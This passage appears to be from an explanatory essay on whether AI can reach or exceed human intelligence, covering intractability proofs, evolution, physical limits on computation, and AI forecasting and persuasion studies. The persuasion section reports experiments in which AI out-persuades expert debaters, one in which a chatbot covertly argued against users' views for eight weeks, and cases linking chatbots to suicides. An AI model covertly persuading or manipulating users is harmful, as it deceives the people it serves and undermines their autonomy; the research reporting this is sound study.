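Guerzhoy tests the original version of the proof by replacing "human behaviour" throughout with "the correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The rest of the proof is unchanged. It would then show that no machine can learn to label those pictures, but neural networks have done this well since 2012. A similar substitution would show that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

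A general problem can be intractable even though many cases of it are easy. The satisfiability problem is to choose "true" or "false" for each of a set of variables so as to meet a list of conditions. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every list. But if each condition involves at most two variables, a computer can solve even very long lists quickly. To show that human behaviour is intractable to learn, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that learning it is one of the hard cases.

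There is some reason to think the right program could be found, because human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. A learner can exploit such structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to try some kinds of pattern before others. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet look for the same small features everywhere in a picture, which helps because a cat can appear anywhere in it. According to the No Free Lunch theorems, all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method can therefore be good at real problems only by being worse at others, most of which never come up.

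A defender of the proof might look for human behaviour that is impossible to learn from examples. People with pencil and paper can carry out complicated procedures, including ciphers designed to hide any pattern. Guerzhoy replies that such a procedure may be much easier to learn if the data include the written intermediate steps. If the data leave out a secret key, no learner could predict the result, but that is hardly an interesting limit on machines. He also thinks most complicated procedures people follow probably already exist as computer code, which a learner could have among its examples.

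Children are some evidence that human behaviour is tractable to learn, though Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that it is. They pick up humanlike behaviour within a few years from a limited number of examples. Presumably they can do this because they inherit biases that suit human life, and engineers can look for useful biases too.

The two sides still disagree. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) restates the objection and lists his reply as a 2026 article in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the proof. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by van Rooij and Guest, still calls AI systems decoys and cites the 2024 paper in support.

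Even a sound version of the theorem would not refute the class claim, because a machine that cannot imitate people might still outperform them. The set B_s contains the things people do in a situation, so a program would fail if it found a better chess move than any person would play. Van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to separate capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, but the formal problem still measures likeness to humans.

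### Evolution as a search that succeeded

At least one search has already produced human intelligence, and it used neither a mathematical model of the brain nor a set of examples of human behaviour. Chalmers turns this into what he calls the evolutionary argument:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did this, people can produce AI.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

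Natural selection has no foresight, so Chalmers thinks that people, who can plan, should in principle be able to get the same result much faster.

The human genome gives an idea of how such a search can work. It has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it would fit into about 750 megabytes. This is not a full description of an adult mind, because a genome works only inside a cell and people learn most of what they know. Still, a random search through all sequences of that length would have been hopeless. Evolution reached the human genome through a very long series of intermediate forms, each good enough to survive and reproduce. So at least one path of small, workable changes leads from very simple organisms to human brains.

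This is awkward for Landgrebe and Smith, because if a blind process could produce a brain without first modelling one, then intelligence can be produced without an adequate model. They could still say that people will never be able to repeat the process, but that claim would be about the resources people have rather than about mathematics.

Guerzhoy uses evolution to argue against claims of intractability. If producing creatures with human-level language is an intractable problem, ordinary physical processes on Earth still produced them. So either a large family of problems that most experts think intractable is actually tractable, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the experts' view than believe in such a coincidence.

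This does not quite refute van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not have to produce a particular kind of intelligent animal, whereas Dr. Ingenia has to reproduce the behaviour of one species. Imitating humans could therefore be intractable even if producing intelligence, which is what matters for the class claim, is tractable.

Chalmers lists several ways to resist the evolutionary argument. One could hold that evolution needed supernatural help, a history too complicated to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. Luck is the most serious of these because people are badly placed to judge how much of it there was. Even if intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion trillion, it will still appear somewhere in a large enough universe, and everyone who wonders how likely it was will live on a planet where it evolved. They will see that evolution succeeded there, just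 as they would if it succeeded almost everywhere. Because of this observer selection effect, the bare fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is poor evidence that it was easy.

Other animals provide better evidence. Octopuses and crows can both solve novel problems, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, long before any of these lineages had large brains. People would be here to ask the question even if crows were stupid, so observer selection does not explain crows' intelligence. Evolution seems able to produce fairly intelligent animals from simple nervous systems without a freak accident. The final step to language and science may still have taken a lot of luck, since on Earth only the human lineage seems to have made it. Evolution might also have needed great luck much earlier, at the origin of life or of complex cells, but engineers would not need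 to repeat those steps.

Observer selection does not show that intelligence is impossible to produce. Even if human brains arose by a one-off accident, their existence shows that matter can be arranged to produce intelligence. Engineers also have an advantage over evolution because they can study existing brains.

A computer might need far too much computing power to repeat evolution's search for intelligence, which used a vast number of organisms over a very long time. According to Alignment Forum's *evolutionary argument for human level ai*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued that computers would need more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law to match the computation behind the whole evolution of intelligence. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so a century of it is 50 doublings, which multiplies computing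 power by about 10¹⁵.

That is a strong objection to rerunning evolution on a computer, but the figure is not a minimum for finding an intelligent program. Natural selection was shaping livers and immune systems at the same time as brains. Each trial lasted an animal's whole life, and all that counted was how many descendants it left. Training a neural network gives much richer feedback, because working out which way to adjust every weight takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. In a network with a trillion weights, each round of training gives a direction of adjustment for every weight, whereas testing one random mutation gives a single result for the whole organism.

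LLMs already show that a search can find highly capable programs with far less computation than evolution used. But they learned from text written by people, who are themselves products of evolution, so their success is not evidence that a search starting from nothing would need as little computation. Engineers do not have to start from nothing, however, and the class claim does not require them to.

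The evolutionary argument leads only to machines that match people. To argue that machines could surpass people, Chalmers relies on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Unlike brain emulation, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible, since people can improve the algorithm or run it for longer. The possible gain over human intelligence depends on how far human brains fall short of what is possible.

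## How much room physics leaves above the human brain

Kelly asks about human intelligence, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He argues that reason is presumably finite, because temperature, space, time and speed all are, as far as science knows. He sees no evidence that the limit of reason is far above the human level.

Intelligence probably has a limit, but the limit could be far above the human level. Speed has a limit too, the speed of light, and that is about ten million times as fast as a cheetah. Kelly also suggests that the limits on intelligence might be only a short distance above us. Even that would leave room for machines to surpass humans in every capacity. To rule this out, some capacity would need to have a limit at the level of the best human.

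If people were already close to a limit of that kind, many should be bunched just below it, as marks bunch at the top of an exam that is too easy. In chess, however, the number of players falls steadily towards the top of the ratings, and the best programs are rated hundreds of points above the world's best player.

### The costs of growing a brain

Natural selection favours a better brain only while it brings a net gain in surviving offspring. Most of the disadvantages come from having to grow and feed an animal and have little to do with thinking. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. That is about twenty watts, or roughly 400 kilocalories a day, which our ancestors had to find even in a famine.

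A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and human babies are born with brains less than a third of adult size. Anthropologists disagree about whether the pelvis or the mother's energy supply does more to limit the length of pregnancy, but neither restricts a machine. After birth, the brain takes about two decades to mature. A longer childhood might produce more knowledgeable adults, but more people would die before having children.

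Signals in a larger brain also have further to travel. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while their rhythms of activity kept similar frequencies. A small number of thick, fast nerve fibres may make up for the extra distance. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles help set these frequencies, because muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals and commands have to reach the muscles within similar times. Jiang therefore doubts that an implant could make people form intentions orders of magnitude faster. This reason does not apply to computers, because they have no muscles.

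### Brains and chips in numbers

| | Human brain | Computer hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | About one spike per second for an average neuron, rarely more than a few hundred | About 2 billion clock cycles per second in an AI chip |
| Signal speed | 0.5 to 120 metres per second | About 200 million metres per second in optical fibre |
| Power | About 20 watts | About 1,000 watts for a B200 chip, hundreds of megawatts for a large data centre |
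| Storage | At most about 50 terabytes in the synapses | As much as the owner can buy |
| Passing on a skill | Months or years of teaching | Minutes to copy a file |

Fast signals allow a machine to be much bigger than a brain. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres per second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in a fibre covers 300 kilometres in that time, so a computer the size of a small country could have the same delay between its most distant parts.

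A chip whose clock ticks a billion times as often as a neuron fires does not think a billion times as fast. The brain's 86 billion neurons all work at once, and an LLM may need hundreds of billions of arithmetic operations to produce one token.

The storage figure comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which multiplies 10¹⁴ synapses by about 5 bits each. Zheng and Meister think people need very little of this space, because someone who learned 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

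Copying may be the largest practical difference between machines and brains. A surgeon's apprentice has to learn the surgeon's skills from the beginning, but a terabyte of model weights takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection, and the copy has every skill of the original.

### Ten bits a second

The estimate of lifetime learning depends on Zheng and Meister's main finding, that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. They calculated this rate from the number of different outcomes a person could produce in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, and 10 bits is a choice among 1,024.

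A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Meister explained to The Transmitter that such a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count toward the rate. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, so they evidently rely on the predictability of English.

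Slow fingers do not seem to explain the low rate, because people memorise information at similar rates. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to memorise one of roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, a rate of 65/5.5 ≈ 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second, and another memorised binary digits at about 5 bits per second. By comparison, a professional player of the video game *StarCraft* manages about 10.

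The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and the brain discards nearly everything it receives. Zheng and Meister find no good explanation for such a narrow bottleneck. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of simple decision-making, yet even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time. One proposal is that early nervous systems steered animals towards food, and an animal that could take only one route had no use for many trains of thought at once. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people cannot have a thousand thoughts in parallel.

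The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, though in 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

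The result also depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits per second for speech measured by its sounds and about 13 measured by its words. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 for memorising digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Jiang adds that a few words can convey a great deal to someone who shares the speaker's knowledge and surroundings, and that the brain might form plans faster than behaviour shows.

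Even 50 bits per second is slow for a machine. An LLM that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four characters per token and one bit per character, produces about 400 bits per second, and a data centre can run many copies at once. Nothing in physics seems to require the human rate. But this measure covers only the rate of choices, not their quality, so a terrible novel scores as well as a good one typed at the same speed.

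### The energy needed to erase a bit

Physics does limit how much computing a given amount of power can buy. A memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses, in the form of heat. The minimum heat is

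E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. This is the Landauer limit. At body temperature, it comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the figure behind the brain's maximum of about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

By most estimates, the brain uses far more energy per operation than the physical minimum for erasing one bit. *More than MACs* (2025) multiplies the average firing rate by the number of synapses and divides by 20 watts, which gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Each operation therefore uses roughly ten million to a hundred million times the minimum. An experiment on blowfly vision, described in *Brain activity and cognition*, gave a similar figure of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, or about 17 million times the minimum.

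Present-day chips are in the same range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives a peak of about 4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule for Nvidia's B200 and assumes about 1 trillion for AI hardware in real use. Sharma uses higher estimates of what the brain computes than *More than MACs* does, and concludes that the brain is still roughly 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as digital hardware. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a logic gate uses about a thousand to a million times the Landauer minimum each time it switches, and a single arithmetic operation involves many switches.

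*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* concludes instead that the brain has almost no room left to improve. It puts the Landauer minimum for the brain's work at 2.37 watts, against the roughly 3 watts the brain spends on computing and communication. The calculation, set out in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), assumes 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, each erasing 128 bits. That rate is more than 6,000 times the 10¹⁵ operations per second that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match the brain. With his figure, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.4 milliwatts, and the brain uses nearly 8,000 times that. The claim that the brain is close to the limit therefore depends on an unusually high estimate of how much it computes.

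Even a brain at the Landauer limit would not be at the limit of intelligence, because a machine can do more computation by using more power, as data centres do. The limit also applies only to erasing information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation in reversible steps that avoid most erasures. Other known bounds on computation are far higher. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second if all its mass-energy went into computing, though nobody knows how to build such a device.

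The number of operations a system performs does not determine how well it thinks. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a better method produces the same list with about 20 million. Similarly, a machine could perform a million times as many operations as a brain and waste nearly all of them. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly uses Landauer-scale limits as a benchmark for energy efficiency, not as a universal score for intelligence.

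### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could far surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter. Bostrom thinks any of these could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

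Fast signals and high clock rates support the first form, speed. At a thousand times human speed, a year's thinking would take less than nine hours. Easy copying and fast connections support the collective form. The case for quality is less direct. A machine can be larger than a skull, so it can keep far more information available at once, but this helps only if its developers find a way to use it well. GreaterWrong's *extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also list "editability" among the advantages of machines. Developers can change part of a program, test the result and undo the change, which nobody can do with a brain.

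Speed alone does not produce better ideas. The writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Chalmers likewise does not count a gain in speed as a gain in intelligence. More time does help with some problems. Chess players, for example, choose better moves when they have longer to think. Kelly objects that thinking alone cannot solve many problems, and he calls the belief that it can "thinkism". He points out that cancer research depends on experiments with living cells, whose metabolism nobody can speed up. A biologist who thought a thousand times faster would therefore spend most of the time waiting for experiments to finish.

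Copies have a different weakness. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts produce at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success (p = 0.01), the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts will succeed is about 95 per cent. But if the system cannot produce the idea at all, p is zero and extra copies do not help. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not independent. There must also be a way to recognise a good answer among the 300. A proof checker can do that in mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for choosing a political strategy.

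Better ideas are more likely to come from better programs, and this is where Chalmers uses what he calls the extension premise: if there is AI at the human level, there will soon be AI above it, absent defeaters. His argument for it is:

1. If people produce human-level AI, they will do so by an extendible method.
2. They will then soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will produce an AI more intelligent than any human.

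The second and third steps follow from Chalmers's definition of an extendible method, so only the first step needs defending. Biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible. Chalmers points out that getting better at it doesn't mean that our babies will be geniuses. Almost every program ever written could be improved, however, and even a brain emulation, run quickly or in large numbers, could help researchers look for an extendible method.

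Chalmers doesn't find it very plausible that humans are at a local maximum, with no easy path from minds like ours to better ones, or that people's ability to create intelligence runs out at exactly their own level. The local maximum is the more serious worry, but it matters most for methods that start from a brain and change it a little at a time, and a learning program can start elsewhere. Imitation is a better reason to expect trouble near the human level, because training a network only to copy people doesn't directly reward it for doing better than they do. Developers can avoid this by also training it on tasks with checkable results.

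Improvement could also slow down above the human level. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If the first machine is 10 per cent above the best human, the gains multiply as 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … and level off at about 21 per cent above that human. These machines would all surpass the best human but never reach superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

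## Whether some tasks allow little improvement on humans

A machine cannot improve on people at a task they already do perfectly, however far physics allows it to exceed the human brain. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, and a careful child can learn to play it without losing. A machine might beat careless opponents more often than the child does, by steering them into traps, but it can only draw against the child.

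If every task counted as a separate capacity, noughts and crosses alone would refute the class claim. That would prove very little, because the game is a tiny part of the capacity for strategy. It would matter much more if the best humans had already reached the limit of a whole capacity, such as forecasting or persuasion.

Chess turned out to have a great deal of room. Chess federations rate players with the Elo system, which converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated d points above an opponent should score

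E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Under the Elo system, equal chess players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game, and a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 0.76. Magnus Carlsen, for years the highest-rated human, is rated about 2,840, and the strongest programs are rated about 3,650. Their lead of about 800 points gives them an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, so Carlsen could expect about one point in a hundred games, perhaps from two draws.

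That figure is only a rough guide, because people earn their ratings against other people and programs earn theirs against other programs. Adding 300 points to every program's rating would not change the predictions for games between programs, but it would change the prediction for Carlsen against a program. Handicap games are a more direct comparison. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have been enough to make the human the favorite. Programs can now give top players a handicap equivalent to 2.4 pawns.

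### Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" in which AI can "blow past human performance" as it did in chess. They think machines won at chess because people calculate slowly, and that most work does not require fast calculation. In many other areas they expect a high "irreducible error", which nobody can avoid because the events are partly random, and they think people are already close to that limit.

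In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion.

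Both predictions could come true without refuting the class claim, because they rule out only "meaningfully" better performance. A machine that forecast very slightly better than the best human team would still exceed humans at forecasting. But it would not "greatly" exceed them, so if many domains were like this, no machine could be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, shows how irreducible error works. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has probability p and someone forecasts q, the expected score is

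(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Better forecasting can reduce only the part of the expected error that comes from misjudging the probability. Suppose an election candidate has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a human forecaster says 70 per cent. The human's expected squared error is 0.25, of which 0.01 comes from misjudging the probability and 0.24 from the uncertainty of the outcome. Even a perfect forecaster would do only slightly better, with an expected error of 0.24.

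But the probability p depends on what a forecaster can find out. Better measurements and models have made today's five-day weather forecast about as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 1980, so much of the error that looked like chance in 1980 came from what meteorologists didn't yet know.

### Forecasting in 2026

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a comparison that nearly meets the conditions of the first prediction. A team of ten professional forecasters and many AI programs answer the same questions, and the programs have no access to the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best programs into one team forecast and those of the professionals into another, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

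On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. The AI team averaged about −20 in the second quarter of 2025, so it typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. It averaged −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer, a difference of about a quarter of one per cent. The summer result was a statistical tie (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual program.

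AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and programs. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a program called laertes was in first place and AI agents held five of the top ten places. When the Cup ended in September, AI systems took the top two places, and no AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The leading bots that Metaculus itself entered had finished 37th in the summer of 2025 and 33rd in the spring of 2026 (*AI forecasting in 2026*).

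None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor. They would expect a tie with a team of trained humans, and winning one open contest takes luck as well as skill. The questions also range well beyond geopolitics; a typical one from the spring was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says that both predictions are "already being falsified", but its evidence on forecasting was that LLMs had overtaken the median member of the public, who is not a trained forecaster.

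Another benchmark, ForecastBench, has produced similar results that are harder to interpret. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that some of the supposedly harder questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered from sports databases and climate records, whereas clients ask about newer and less clear-cut situations. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but its objection is fair.

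Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters can see the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 forecasters and found none that had demonstrably beaten the price they were shown. A program can therefore do well on these questions by copying a number that people produced.

### A ceiling or a passing tie

A forecasting program that ties with the best humans may have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or it may be about to overtake them. A single season's scores cannot distinguish the two cases. The percentage of correct answers doesn't help either, since Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions were about whether the sun would rise.

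If AI systems kept improving at other kinds of reasoning over several more seasons but stayed level with professional forecasters, a ceiling on forecasting ability would become more likely. It still wouldn't be certain, since a program that learned mainly from human writing might get stuck at the human level for that reason alone.

Combining forecasts is another test. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance, and the professionals put it at 60 and the programs at 80. The average is exactly right, and its expected Brier score is 0.01 better than either team's. If such averages regularly beat both teams, neither team is at the ceiling. If they don't, a team may still be below the ceiling, as happened in chess. After 1997 the former world champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, according to *AI is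 not normal technology*, the human no longer added anything. The programs still went on improving after that.

As with chess ratings, a gap among the best human forecasters would suggest that some of them could still improve. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says that a forecasting team called Samotsvety consistently beats ordinary superforecasters, though he considers its published record partly an advertisement.

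Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of predictions about American football and film takings, makes the case for a low ceiling on forecasting accuracy. Prediction markets had only 3 to 6 per cent less error than simple statistical models, so perhaps the models had already captured nearly everything predictable. Alexander replies that football leagues deliberately keep games uncertain by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams, while nobody does this for wars. On the football questions, the markets' Brier score was only about 0.04 better than the 0.25 from always saying 50 per cent. Metaculus professionals beat that baseline by about 0.13 on their questions.

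That leaves the professionals with a score of about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of it is irreducible. Alexander thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. By his rough arithmetic, if an event was going to happen and the market priced it at 50 per cent, even the best possible forecaster would usually raise that price only to between 54 and 62 per cent. That would be worth a lot to a trader, but it is a much smaller advantage than machines have over humans in chess.

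Researchers can measure directly how far humans fall short of perfect play in chess endgames, because computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, and no grandmaster could find them. Researchers can't make the same measurement for election forecasting, because nobody has worked out how accurate a forecast could be.

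### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI directly with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of participants who had chatted about something non-political.

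Ordinary members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points towards their side, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3, and AI by about 14. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations, after which they moved opinion by 9.7 points.

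Speed explained much of the difference. The AI answered almost at once with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so the AI did not win by being more accurate.

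This result fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's general view that slowness holds people back in very few tasks. It also suggests that expert persuaders are much less persuasive than it is possible to be, at least in text. But their prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, and people can agree with a stranger about policy without giving anything up.

In another of the experiments, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to an earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, also applies here. In their essay, they point out that people often donate to charity voluntarily,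 so success is little evidence of an ability to persuade anyone to do something dangerous.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a custom-built chatbot to study persuasion in everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. These arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group's opinions by 0.36. The shifts in support for a payment of $1,500 a month were about 1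 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject. Even among people who received a persuasive message, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The sentences mentioning basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in the open one, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that volume matters.

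The experiment by Velez and colleagues had no human persuaders, so it cannot show whether AI is better than people at covert persuasion. A human assistant with the same instructions would also have had to wait for someone to mention the economy.

A fair test of the prediction itself would compare AI with people who are good at getting others to harm themselves, such as experienced fraudsters, and the harm would have to be real enough to matter. No university ethics board would approve such a test. *AI is not normal technology* mentions suicides and an attempted assassination that people have linked to chatbots, but such cases don't show that a chatbot is more persuasive than a determined human manipulator.

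### Knowledge that needs slow experiments

Kelly's complaint about "thinkism" concerns a different limit, the need for experiments. He writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations cannot fully replace experiments, because they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and checking them against reality takes time.

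Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, argues that AI has transformed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because they offer plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right answers, and that cancer research does not. He uses the atomic bomb as a historical example. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for about 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80 per cent went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium.

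Better thinking could reduce the number of drug trials needed, even though faster thinking would not shorten each trial. If one candidate drug in ten works, a laboratory that tests them one at a time needs ten trials on average to find one that works. If better judgement raises the success rate to one in two, it needs two on average. Mukunda accepts that intelligence might improve the success rate, though each trial would still take years.

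Slow experiments therefore limit people's progress at least as much as machines'. They would threaten the class claim only if people already learned everything possible from the available evidence. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson showed that they do not. He noticed a connection between medical papers about fish oil and separate papers about Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and proposed fish oil as a treatment. A later clinical trial gave the idea some support. Swanson did this without experiments, by reading two sets of papers that did not cite each other, and a machine can read far more papers than he could.

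Sometimes there is too little evidence to answer a question. Mukunda cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. A machine with the same data might be no better at picking the right theory, but it could still surpass physicists by thinking of a cheaper experiment.

### Whether anything is beyond human understanding

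In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls humans "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He thinks that machines could be universal explainers too, and that they might have more memory and think faster, but that no machine could grasp an explanation that humans never could.

His argument resembles the one about universal computers, which can all run every program and differ only in speed and memory. He holds that understanding is a kind of computation, and that people can carry out any computation if they have enough time and enough paper, or a computer to help them. He concludes that a superior mind could not understand anything that people, given those aids, could not.

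The weak point in this argument is the step from carrying out a computation to understanding it. Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding the language. He used the example to argue that running the right program is not enough to give a machine a mind, but it also applies to people. Someone who worked through a superintelligent program by hand for a million years might produce its answers without understanding any of them. Deutsch can reply that people would not have to follow the program blindly, since they could look for their own explanation, as they did with quantum mechanics. It is disputed, though, whether they would always find one.

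The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that some theories are beyond human understanding. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. A monkey's mind can grasp things that a rat's cannot, and a human's can grasp things that a monkey's cannot. McGinn sees no reason for the series to end with humans. He thinks that how brains produce consciousness has a natural explanation, and that human minds are closed to it.

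The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which lie beyond their abilities. He points out that a rat can learn to run many mazes but not one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky regards human intelligence as a biological endowment like any other. The inborn structure that lets children learn a language from limited examples also makes other things hard or impossible for them to learn.

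Deutsch's side can answer that rats don't build explanations, so their failures aren't evidence about creatures that do. People have also come to understand things that were no use to their ancestors, such as the insides of stars. But these examples include only successes. If some explanations were out of human reach, nobody could list them, and science would look much as it does now.

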